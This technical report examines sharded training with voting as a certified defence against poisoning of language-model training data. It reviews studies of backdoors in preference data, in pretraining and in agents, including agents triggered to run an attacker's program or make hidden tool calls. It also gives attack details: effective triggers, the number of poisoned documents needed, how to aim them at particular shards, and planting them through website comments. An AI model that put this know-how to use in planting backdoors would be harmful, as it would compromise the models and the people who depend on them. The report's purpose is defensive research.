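The models agree even though a shard of 100 examples cannot contain an example for each of 150 tools. This is probably because they share the pretrained model and the tool descriptions in the prompt. They may have learned little from their shards beyond how to use these.

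The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for OLMo-2-1B without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker do not compare the system with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost to sharding is unknown. Some of the wrong choices may also have had large radii.

An attacker who could add examples might change which tools are among the 150 most common, which would alter many shards at once. Every shard has exactly 100 examples, which suggests that examples were assigned by position in a list, since a hash would give shards of roughly 90 to 110. Assignment by position would void the certificate for inserted examples. It is therefore safest to read the certificate as covering only edits to the 50,000 examples already selected.

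The certificate's limit also applies to the number of bad examples, regardless of who wrote them. Xu and colleagues had three language models write the worked examples. If one model had been compromised, far more than 249 examples could have been bad.

### The cost of asking 500 models

Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor because 500 models ran one after another, each taking 0.3 seconds, the same as the original model. Ghitu and Wicker note that running them in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but it would not reduce the computation.

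They also tried training only the last three of the model's 16 layers. The first 13 layers are then identical in every shard model, so the system can run them once and share the result. This made answers up to 5.9 times faster, or about 25 seconds each. But accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

Some of the remaining overhead comes from running the models separately. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), recent serving systems can batch requests for different adapters that share a pretrained model. They apply the shared weights to the whole batch at once and compute only each adapter's small correction separately. Five hundred shard models built on one base model suit this approach well, though the processor still has to do the arithmetic for 500 answers.

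Using fewer shards would save more. Mohgaonkar and colleagues got stronger guarantees from fewer shards, and they call for similar certificates for networks of ordinary, finite width. A developer would need those certificates, extended from changed labels to changed text, before using this approach on a language model.

### Preference data in 20 shards

A second set of tests used preference data, which developers use to train a model to give helpful and harmless replies. Each example contains a conversation and two possible replies, one marked as better. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better reply more likely relative to the other. The dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training examples according to *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). Ghitu and Wicker split it into 20 shards, so each would hold about 8,000 examples.

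The table gives the share of test prompts for which the first token of the answer was certified as stable. The numbers in brackets are the average length, in tokens, of the certified beginning of the answer.

| Changed examples (r) | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (6.14) | 86.3% (5.75) | 91.8% (6.30) |
| 3 | 83.2% (2.82) | 66.2% (2.55) | 79.7% (3.46) |
| 5 | 70.2% (1.44) | 45.2% (1.26) | 67.4% (2.08) |
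| 7 | 58.5% (0.74) | 26.8% (0.59) | 50.2% (1.22) |
| 9 | 45.5% (0.50) | 9.6% (0.25) | 22.5% (0.45) |

With one changed example, the certificate covers about six tokens, less than a sentence. With nine changed examples, or 0.006% of the dataset, it covers half a token or less on average. For nine changes, Run-off Election, the two-round vote, raised the share of first tokens certified to between 42% and 62%, and the length of text certified to about one token.

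Validity held up better than stability. The harmful output in this test was the helpful but possibly unsafe reply in the dataset. Targeted Partition Aggregation certified 20 to 25 tokens on average against one change and 8 to 9 against nine changes. This is expected, since many different tokens can break stability but only one continues the harmful reply.

Ghitu and Wicker also certified prompts in groups of 100, because an attacker has to use the same poisoned examples for all of them. Against nine changes, this raised the certified share of first tokens from 26–55% to 93–99%, and the certified length to more than 21 tokens. A group certificate of 93% means that at least 93 of the 100 prompts are safe, but it doesn't identify which ones, so it may be of little use to someone with one important question.

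### An attack that touched every shard

The certificates cover at most ten changes in this setting, but Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real, much larger attack from Fu and colleagues' *PoisonBench*. The attacker adds "What do you think?" to the end of a prompt and rewrites the preferred reply to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. A model trained on enough of these examples tends to mention the chosen subject when a prompt ends with that question. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the preference data, while Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10%.

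Attack success here means the increase in how often replies mentioned the subject, compared with a model trained on clean data. The vote reduced it in all 24 comparisons, to at most 5.73%. For OLMo-1B and Tesla, it fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.73% with the vote, and for Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, it fell from 40.5% to 2.90%. The vote also reduced a side effect that appeared without the trigger. The single OLMo model's rate of mentioning Tesla differed from a clean model's by about 26 percentage points, and the vote cut that difference to about 6.

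The certificate cannot explain these results. Ten per cent of 160,800 is about 16,000 poisoned examples, or 800 per shard. If each one lands in a random shard, the chance that a particular shard receives none is

(1 − 1/20)^16,000 ≈ 10⁻³⁵⁶.

All 20 shards were therefore touched, and the attack was about 1,600 times larger than the largest possible radius.

Overfitting to the poisoned examples may be part of the reason, since each shard model learned from 800 of them instead of 16,000. Ghitu and Wicker also trained each shard model for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, to keep the total number of steps the same. At the same learning rate, a model trained for a twentieth of the steps will usually end up closer to its starting weights, and it may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor.

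Voting by token can also suppress a backdoor that every shard model has learned. Suppose each of the 20 models, answering alone, mentions Tesla in half its replies, at one of ten places chosen at random. At any one place, only about one model in 20 is about to write "Tesla", and the others will normally outvote it, so the combined reply would hardly ever mention Tesla. Voting would remove harmless variety in the same way. An attacker could get around this by training the models to put the same words in the same place every time, for example at the start of the reply.

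Measuring the attack success rate of each shard model alone would help to distinguish these explanations. If most of the individual models rarely mention Tesla, training on less data or for less time protected them. If they often mention it, the protection came from the vote.

The trigger in this test, "What do you think?", was also weak for at least some models. When Fu and colleagues tried the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 5.6% of the time with that trigger and 93.6% of the time with "energy saving mode". They suggest that phrases unrelated to the surrounding text make better triggers. Nobody has yet tested a sharded language model against the attack with the stronger trigger.

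### Sampled answers and the assumption of determinism

The certificate requires repeatable votes, which Levine and Feizi ensured by fixing the random seed for training. Text generation adds a second source of randomness, because language models usually sample each token according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how random this sampling is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.

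Ghitu and Wicker ran their stability tests at a temperature of 0.25 and their validity tests at 0.15. At 0.25, a token four times as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes 4⁴ = 256 times as likely, which removes most but not all of the randomness.

At higher temperatures, the effect on the votes is large. Suppose each of 20 shard models gives one token an 80% chance and another a 20% chance. The first token gets 16 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the certified radius averages about six and typically varies by about two from one draw to the next, even though the training data have not changed.

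A developer can solve this by computing the random numbers from the shard's index, the prompt and the position in the answer, which makes each vote a fixed function of the shard again. But the certificate covers only that one draw. A user who asks for a new answer to the same prompt gets new votes with a new radius.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers either. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a model can give different answers to the same prompt depending on whether it processes the prompt alone or in a batch with others. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and in fast software that order depends on the batch size. When two tokens are almost tied, those digits determine which one is selected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism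 in LLM Inference* (2025) finds similar differences when the type or number of graphics processors changes, and reports that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates them.

Running all the shard models in one batch to save money could invalidate the certificate. Rounding errors do not invalidate it if they would have been the same without the poison. But if a poisoned model can change the batch size, for instance by ending its answer early, it can slightly alter the clean models' calculations. Keeping the batch size fixed would prevent this.

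A simple precaution is to treat the shard of any model whose top two tokens are nearly tied as poisoned, and to subtract one from the certified radius for each such model. This should reduce the radius only slightly when the models are confident. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8.

### The pretrained model that all voters share

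Every shard model in these tests starts from the same pretrained weights. A poisoned document in the pretraining data can therefore influence all 500 votes, and the certificate does not protect against even one such document. In the worst case, all 500 models vote for the attacker's tool. The certificate would then correctly guarantee that altering a few hundred fine-tuning examples could not change this result.

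Backdoors planted in pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and preferences. When the trigger appeared, the models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts.

Hu and colleagues tested the case closest to the tool-calling experiment. Their backdoor makes an agent download and run the attacker's program when it sees a file path containing a particular company's name. They gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. On their 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the agent's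 conversation format. The backdoor began to work once the model learned that format from the clean examples.

In a sharded system, every model trained on a clean shard would learn that same format. The vote might still block some attacks, because succeeding at least once in 32 attempts is easier than winning a vote. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts could come from an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt, and a behaviour that rare would usually lose the vote. On prompts where most attempts succeed, the attacker would tend to win it.

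Other experiments showed that clean training can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training with extra fine-tuning, which reduced the attack success rate on a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model almost to zero. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor in models of three sizes, although that backdoor came from earlier fine-tuning, not pretraining. The results may differ because of the type of backdoor or how closely the clean examples relate to it.

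Where clean training removes backdoors, sharding may weaken the effect because each model gets only 1/k of the clean examples. In a test on GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues needed at least 100 examples aimed at the planted behaviour to bring the attack success rate below 30%. Each shard in the tool-calling test contains 100 examples, none of them chosen to target that behaviour.

### Distilling the vote into one model

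A developer who cannot run 500 models for every answer could have them vote once on a set of prompts, then train a single model on the winning answers. This is called distillation, and the new model is the student. The student takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size.

The student's guarantee follows from the guarantees of the answers it learned from, assuming that the prompts are clean and fixed and that the student's training is deterministic. If an attacker's budget is no larger than the smallest certified radius among the answers, none of them can change, so the student cannot change either. If the budget is larger, at least one answer might change, and no theorem limits how much one changed answer can alter the student. The student's certified radius is therefore the smallest radius among the answers in its training set, and it is the same for every input. If 9,999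 answers have a radius of 249 and one has a radius of 3, the student's radius is 3.

This rule is strict for text, because an answer's radius is already the smallest among its tokens. A thousand answers of 100 tokens each require 100,000 votes, and the closest vote determines the guarantee. In the preference tests, 5% to 14% of first tokens were not certified against even one change, so a student trained on all those answers would have a radius of zero.

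Discarding the weak answers gives limited protection, because poison can also affect which answers the developer discards. Suppose the developer keeps only answers that lead by at least 100 votes. One changed vote can move a lead by two, so an answer that leads by 99 can enter the training set and one that leads by 100 can drop out. The student is safe against nine changes only if no lead is close to 100, for example if every lead is at most 80 or at least 120. With thousands of answers, such a gap is unlikely.

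*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) tests PATE, a privacy method in which a student model learns from a noisy vote among models trained on separate shards. A minimum vote threshold filtered out uncertain and backdoored examples, which made the student more accurate and lowered the attack success rate.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate teacher model on each data source, combined the teachers' predictions token by token, and trained a student on the resulting answers. In one test, two teachers both learned to end their replies with a joke, and each also learned a different planted opening word. The combined teachers added the joke in 305 of 320 replies and the student in 301, and neither ever used a planted word. So a student can keep most of what the teachers agree on. The method has no certificate,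 and the researchers point out that a limit on the number of poisoned examples would be of little use when an attacker may corrupt everything from one source.

Their simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it. This lets a single clean teacher block a planted word, but it also lets a single bad teacher block a useful one. When one of four teachers had not learned to tell jokes, the jokes disappeared from all 128 test replies. Using the second-lowest probability instead restored them in 104. With an odd number of teachers, the middle probability would be the median. Another of their rules falls back on the pretrained model when the teachers disagree, which makes it even more important that the pretrained model is clean.

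Distillation also lets an attacker target the prompts. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) altered images so that a clean teacher assigned them to the attacker's class, and added a trigger to them. The student learned the backdoor from the teacher's labels. If something similar works with text, the student could learn a backdoor even if every answer in the training set had a large certified radius, so the developer would have to protect the prompts as carefully as the shards.

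## The 250-document experiments in language-model pretraining

The fine-tuning certificates do not cover the pretrained model that all the shard models share. A developer could also shard the pretraining corpus, but whether that is worth doing depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Souly and colleagues measured this in October 2025, in what were then the largest experiments on pretraining poisoning.

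### Seventy-two training runs

The experiments used models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half as much and twice as much text, making 24 combinations in all, each run with three random seeds.

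To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly degraded. The table shows the results with 250 poisoned documents. The final column comes from charts published by Anthropic and is approximate.

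| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it did not need more poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model's perplexity began to climb after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

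The threshold therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to respond to the trigger about 45% of the way through training, after training on about 110 of them. The smallest model began to respond at about 75%, after about 190 documents, and ended with the weakest backdoor. With three runs per combination, this difference could be partly noise, but it is relevant to sharding because shard models are small.

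Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

### Density, order and later clean training

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They started from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, instead of training from scratch. They varied the proportion of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

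The attack's success again depended mainly on the total number of poisoned texts the model had trained on, and the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. Density mattered somewhat, since the attack needed more poisoned texts when more of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. When they filled whole batches of 1,024 texts with poison, a strong backdoor took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 texts.

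This would rarely limit an attacker who poisons a sharded corpus. Training on a shard of 13 billion tokens takes 6,500 steps at 2 million tokens per step, so 250 documents scattered through the shard would mostly fall in different batches.

The stage of training made little difference either. With the learning rate held constant, about four fully poisoned batches were enough to implant the backdoor a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through, and almost at the end. Clean training afterwards slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues had too few cases to determine the relationship.

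### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the language switch with more than 80% success from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

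They also fitted formulas to the results. For Llama, with n examples of which r are poisoned,

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^r).

The success rate stays constant if 0.86^r × log n does, so r needs to grow only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. If this formula applied to each shard separately, splitting 100,000 examples into 20 shards of 5,000 would reduce the number of poisoned examples needed per shard by about two. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives a reduction of about three. Other formulas could fit the same data, but a developer who shards would hope for a threshold that hardly falls as the shard shrinks.

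The order of the training data mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When all the poisoned examples came first, long clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. With the poisoned examples at the end, 100 produced an effective backdoor but 20 did not.

The number of poisoned examples needed depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it was about 20 at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. Developers can therefore partly control this threshold, although a lower learning rate also slows the learning of everything else.

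### A certificate against 250 documents

A certificate that covers 250 poisoned documents requires more than 500 shards. With 501 shards and a unanimous vote, the certified radius is 250. If one shard model votes for another token, the radius drops to 249.

Splitting the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens into 501 shards leaves about 519 million tokens in each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, well below the smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to derive the rule. Together, the 501 models would have as many parameters as the original, so running them all would take about as much compute per token but produce much worse text.

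Unanimity is also unrealistic for most tokens. Suppose the leading token typically gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up 20%. The gap is then 40% of k, which exceeds 500 votes only with more than 1,250 shards. Each shard would hold about 208 million tokens, enough to train a model of 10 million parameters. Models that small would probably agree less often, which would raise the required number of shards further.

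A much larger corpus would make the certificate less impractical, because it would still have to cover only 250 poisoned documents. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Split into 501 shards, that corpus would provide 30 billion tokens per shard, enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Such models can write fluent text, but running all 501 would take about 95 times as much computation as running the single 8-billion-parameter model, and the vote would still have to be unanimous.

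### Twenty shards without a certificate

A developer who gives up the certificate can use far fewer shards. Splitting the 260-billion-token corpus into 20 shards would put 13 billion tokens in each, enough to train a 650-million-parameter model. Souly and colleagues' smallest model was close to this, with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens.

If 250 poisoned documents are distributed at random among these 20 shards, every shard will almost certainly contain some, and 250 is far more than the ten documents that a certificate could cover. But each shard would hold only about 12, and the 600-million-parameter models did not learn the backdoor even from 100, so probably none of the shard models would learn it.

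If the threshold holds for each shard separately, the attacker would need to get roughly 250 documents into a shard to flip it. That takes about 5,000 documents scattered at random over the 20 shards, or 2,750 if the attacker can aim them at 11 shards. Since the true threshold may be anywhere above 100, it is safer for a defender to assume 2,000 scattered documents or 1,100 aimed ones. Across these estimates, the attack would take roughly 4 to 20 times as many documents as the 250 that work against a single model.

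These figures are inferred, because no published experiment appears to have pretrained language models on separate shards of a poisoned corpus and measured how many documents change the vote. The inference about a single shard is fairly strong, because a shard model is a small model trained on a small corpus, like those Souly and colleagues trained. The inference from one shard to the vote is weaker and depends on what the attacker wants the system to produce.

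Flipping 11 models may not be enough if the attacker wants gibberish. Each flipped model would vote for a more or less random token, so their votes would scatter over a large vocabulary, and the nine clean models could still win if a few of them agreed. An attacker who wants a fixed phrase may win with much less than a majority, because all the flipped models vote for the same token. If no token gets more than four clean votes, five flipped models are enough to win. Flipping five shards takes only about 1,250 documents if the attacker can choose which shards they go into.

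Five thousand documents is also not many for the owner of a big website. To reach the final training set, though, they must first be crawled and then survive curation, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes.

### Behaviours that need more than 250 examples

The figure of 250 documents is specific to one behaviour and one way of training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent on a harder behaviour, which was to make a hidden, harmful tool call alongside the correct one once the system date reached a chosen year. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

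The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it usually was. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the data increased. These results agree with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction, but the number needed here was several times higher than theirs.

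In the tool-calling system that Ghitu and Wicker certified, each shard had only 100 examples. If SilentCall's threshold applied there, an attacker could not plant this behaviour in a shard even by poisoning every example in it. (The threshold might well be lower with more passes over the data or a higher learning rate.)

Near the threshold, whether a single model acquires the backdoor depends partly on chance. At one such setting, four runs that differed only in their random seeds ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A vote across shard models would average out some of this variation. If each of 20 shard models independently has a 30% chance of acquiring the backdoor, the chance that at least 11 acquire it is about 2%. At 70% per model, it is about 95%. A modest increase in poison per shard could therefore take the whole system from fairly safe to almost certainly compromised.

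Pallakonda and colleagues also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the installed backdoors fired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, which makes them easier to notice. This could constrain an attacker who concentrates poison in a few small fine-tuning shards, but it would hardly matter for a pretraining shard with millions of clean pages.

The evidence from pretraining is similar. Hu and colleagues tested their agentic backdoor with 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, and the success rate was only 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Raising the poison to 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, increased the success rate to 20%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and a run with an intermediate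 amount of poison did slightly worse than the one with 2,500 documents. Still, 250 documents would clearly not have been enough to make this attack reliable.

Model size also affected the attack's success when Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text with the same poison rate. With their more effective kind of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Smaller shard models may therefore resist complex backdoors better than the 250-document results suggest, though partly because they would be worse at complex tasks in general.

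### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In the experiments above, clean data mostly had no effect on the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean examples made a backdoor form.

In their main test, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

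The researchers' explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the model can associate the behaviour with either. The clean examples contain the task without the name, which helps the model link the behaviour to the name. Replacing these clean examples with general instruction data produced no German answers.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a regression model. In this report's notation, the fraction of the behaviour that the model learns to show after the trigger is

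L = 1 / (1 + c/r + c/(a + q(n − r))).

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure the model's resistance to changing its behaviour, expressed as a number of imaginary examples that lack the behaviour. As the clean data grow, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/r), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In this formula, the model's resistance equals a fixed number of examples regardless of the dataset's size, which is one possible reason why the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant.

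It also suggests why sharding could work even when every shard has the same poisoned fraction as the whole. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and closely matching clean data (q = 1), 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples give L = 0.76. If these examples are split evenly across 20 shards, each shard has 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, which give L = 0.14. L is lower because each shard has much less poison to overcome the same resistance.

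The experimental results did not follow the formula exactly. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German answers at a peak rate of 21%, and 1,500 at a peak rate of 78%. Doubling the clean data to 200,000 examples almost removed the effect of 500 poisoned ones. With batches of 64 examples or fewer, 500 poisoned examples had no effect, apparently because most batches contained no poison.

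In pretraining, a backdoor can form with poison in far fewer of the batches than in the number-list experiments. If the 13-billion-parameter model processes 2 million tokens per step, one of the 250 poisoned documents appears about every 520 steps. Fewer may be enough because Souly and colleagues' documents showed the planted behaviour openly, whereas the number lists carried only a faint trace of it. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

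A developer who shards cannot rely on adding clean text to a shard to protect it. Most web shards probably contain plenty of contrasting text already. Souly and colleagues always included it in their fine-tuning sets, matching every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. Testing a suspicious batch of documents by training a model on them alone is also unreliable, because the documents may have an effect only when mixed with clean ones.

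### Damage that follows the fraction

Backdoors seem to depend mostly on the number of poisoned documents, but general damage to a model follows the poisoned fraction more closely. Halder and colleagues found a power law for perplexity on clean text in models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, pretrained with either gibberish or language-switching text mixed in.

Random sharding leaves the poisoned fraction α about the same in every shard, so the shard models all get worse together and voting cannot correct the damage. The damage from 250 documents in 260 billion tokens is probably negligible, but nobody has measured it. Halder and colleagues used much larger fractions than backdoor studies do, and say that very small fractions need further experiments.

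The exponent determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. If the training objective changed smoothly with α, the damage would in theory be proportional to α², so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. In the simplified regression model that Halder and colleagues use to explain this, the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one typical setting, the damage is proportional to α when data are ample and to √α when they are scarce. At α = 0.01%, ignoring constants, the damage would be 0.01% with ample data and 1% with scarce data.

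If language models behave in the same way, shrinking the shards without shrinking the models would make each shard model more sensitive to poison. An example would be splitting Llama 3 8B's corpus into 95 shards and training an 8-billion-parameter model on each. Keeping the original number of tokens per parameter would avoid this problem but require smaller models. Either way, sharding limits this kind of damage only when most of the poison falls in a minority of the shards, so that the other models can outvote the ones trained on those shards.

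## Poison spread across many websites and many wordings

To poison most of the shards, an attacker needs many documents that the developer will not merge or discard as duplicates. Many websites publish text from strangers, which makes this easier. One 2026 study estimated how much of this text ends up in training data, and another tested poison that varied in topic and style between documents.

### Comments on other people's pages

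In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment left on a web page would reach a pretraining corpus. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open corpora. Working on saved copies of the pages rather than live websites, they replaced real comments with their own text, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the pages through the tools that produced the Olmo 3 corpus.

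| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Together, the three filters passed 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Document-level deduplication removed none of the remaining pages, because the same comment on two websites appears on two different pages.

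Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for their backdoor. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get that many into the corpus, while one who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. However, only about 23% of pages with comments accept them without an account, and some websites have protections against automated posting that a saved page does not show.

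It is also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents. Souly and colleagues' documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, whereas 250 comments of this length would contain roughly 12,500.

The filters were not detecting the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the altered pages, and repeated attempts to improve the planted comments did not significantly raise their survival. The rest of the page probably matters more than the comment. Advertising does not work as a route for outside text, however. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the same archive and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only after the crawler saves the page.

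### What the comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues also pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with comments that favoured one brand over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5% of the time when trained without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

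Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The two poisoned models fell to 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean one. Smaller models kept more of the bias. At the highest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its original shift, while the largest model kept less than 15%.

These runs give a rough idea of what sharding would do. Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trained on a twentieth as much text as the largest, with the same fraction of poison. A shard model would get the same amount of text and the same fraction of poison if the largest model's corpus were split at random into 20 shards. The table shows how many percentage points poison moved each model's score, compared with a clean model of the same size.

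| Poisoned share of tokens | 1.3B, before tuning | 65M, before tuning | 1.3B, after tuning | 65M, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +9.5 | +3.3 | +5.5 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +18.6 | +2.6 | +7.4 |

Before tuning, the shard-sized model moved about a quarter as far as the large one at the lowest poison rate and half as far at the middle rate. At the highest rate the two moved equally far, presumably because a twentieth of the poison was enough for nearly the full effect. After tuning, the shard-sized model was more biased than the large one at the middle and highest rates.

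Each score uses only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of brands, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that sharding could make this kind of bias worse when poison is plentiful, because it replaces one large model with many small ones that retain more of the poison's effect. A vote would not correct a preference that most of the shard models share.

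### Poison that varies in topic and style

Hu and colleagues planted the agentic backdoor described earlier using poisoned documents that varied widely in topic and style. Its trigger, a file path, is ordinary text that a user's request could already contain. They also tested a rare string as a trigger, which the attacker has to get into the agent's input.

When poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the ordinary trigger had a 92.7% attack success rate over 32 tries on the 4-billion-parameter agent, compared with 10.5% for the rare trigger. These are averages over three training runs, which ranged from 88% to 97% for the ordinary trigger and from 4% to 20% for the rare one.

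The success rate per attempt, which matters more in a vote, was 50.9% for the ordinary trigger and 1.8% for the rare one. If every shard model had the backdoor, the attacker could expect to win the vote on many prompts with the ordinary trigger but would almost always lose with the rare one.

The attack was much weaker with fewer documents. The 1.4% success rate reported earlier for 2,500 documents came from the rare trigger, and three runs on smaller models, also using 2,500 documents, reached 0.1% at most. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues found that the attack never succeeded after the full training process in five runs. But single runs are noisy. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% for the one with 1.7 billion and 0.8% for the one with 4 billion.

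A certificate against 2,500 poisoned documents requires at least 5,001 shards. Splitting 100 billion tokens into that many shards leaves about 20 million tokens in each, enough to train a model with 1 million parameters. A certificate against the 500,000 poisoned documents used at the 0.1% rate would require more than a million shards of about 100,000 tokens each.

If no certificate is required, far fewer shards might be enough. If 2,500 documents fall at random into 20 shards, each shard gets about 125, half the number that had no effect in the five runs. All 20 shards would contain poison, but probably none would be flipped. With 500,000 documents, each shard would get about 25,000. The closest test is the run with 50,000 documents and 0.6 billion parameters, where the rare trigger worked on only 0.6% of prompts. Nobody has tested the ordinary trigger in a comparable run, so it is unclear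 whether 20 shards would stop the more dangerous version.

### One attacker, many documents

The budget r in a certificate counts documents, which is a poor measure of how many people or how much effort an attack involves. One person with a program that posts comments can alter thousands of pages on unrelated websites. Each altered page is a separate document with its own surrounding text, so hashing spreads the pages across the shards, and each page uses up one unit of the budget.

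The number of websites is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort because many sites run the same software. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a system for publishing websites, on 85.2% of the pages with comments. A method that works on one WordPress site may work on many others.

If an attacker posted a million comments, about 40,000 would reach the corpus at the measured survival rates, and a certificate would need more than 80,000 shards. The web portion of the *Olmo 3* data pool has 9.67 billion documents averaging about 840 tokens. Splitting it into 80,000 shards would leave about 100 million tokens in each, enough to train a model with 5 million parameters.

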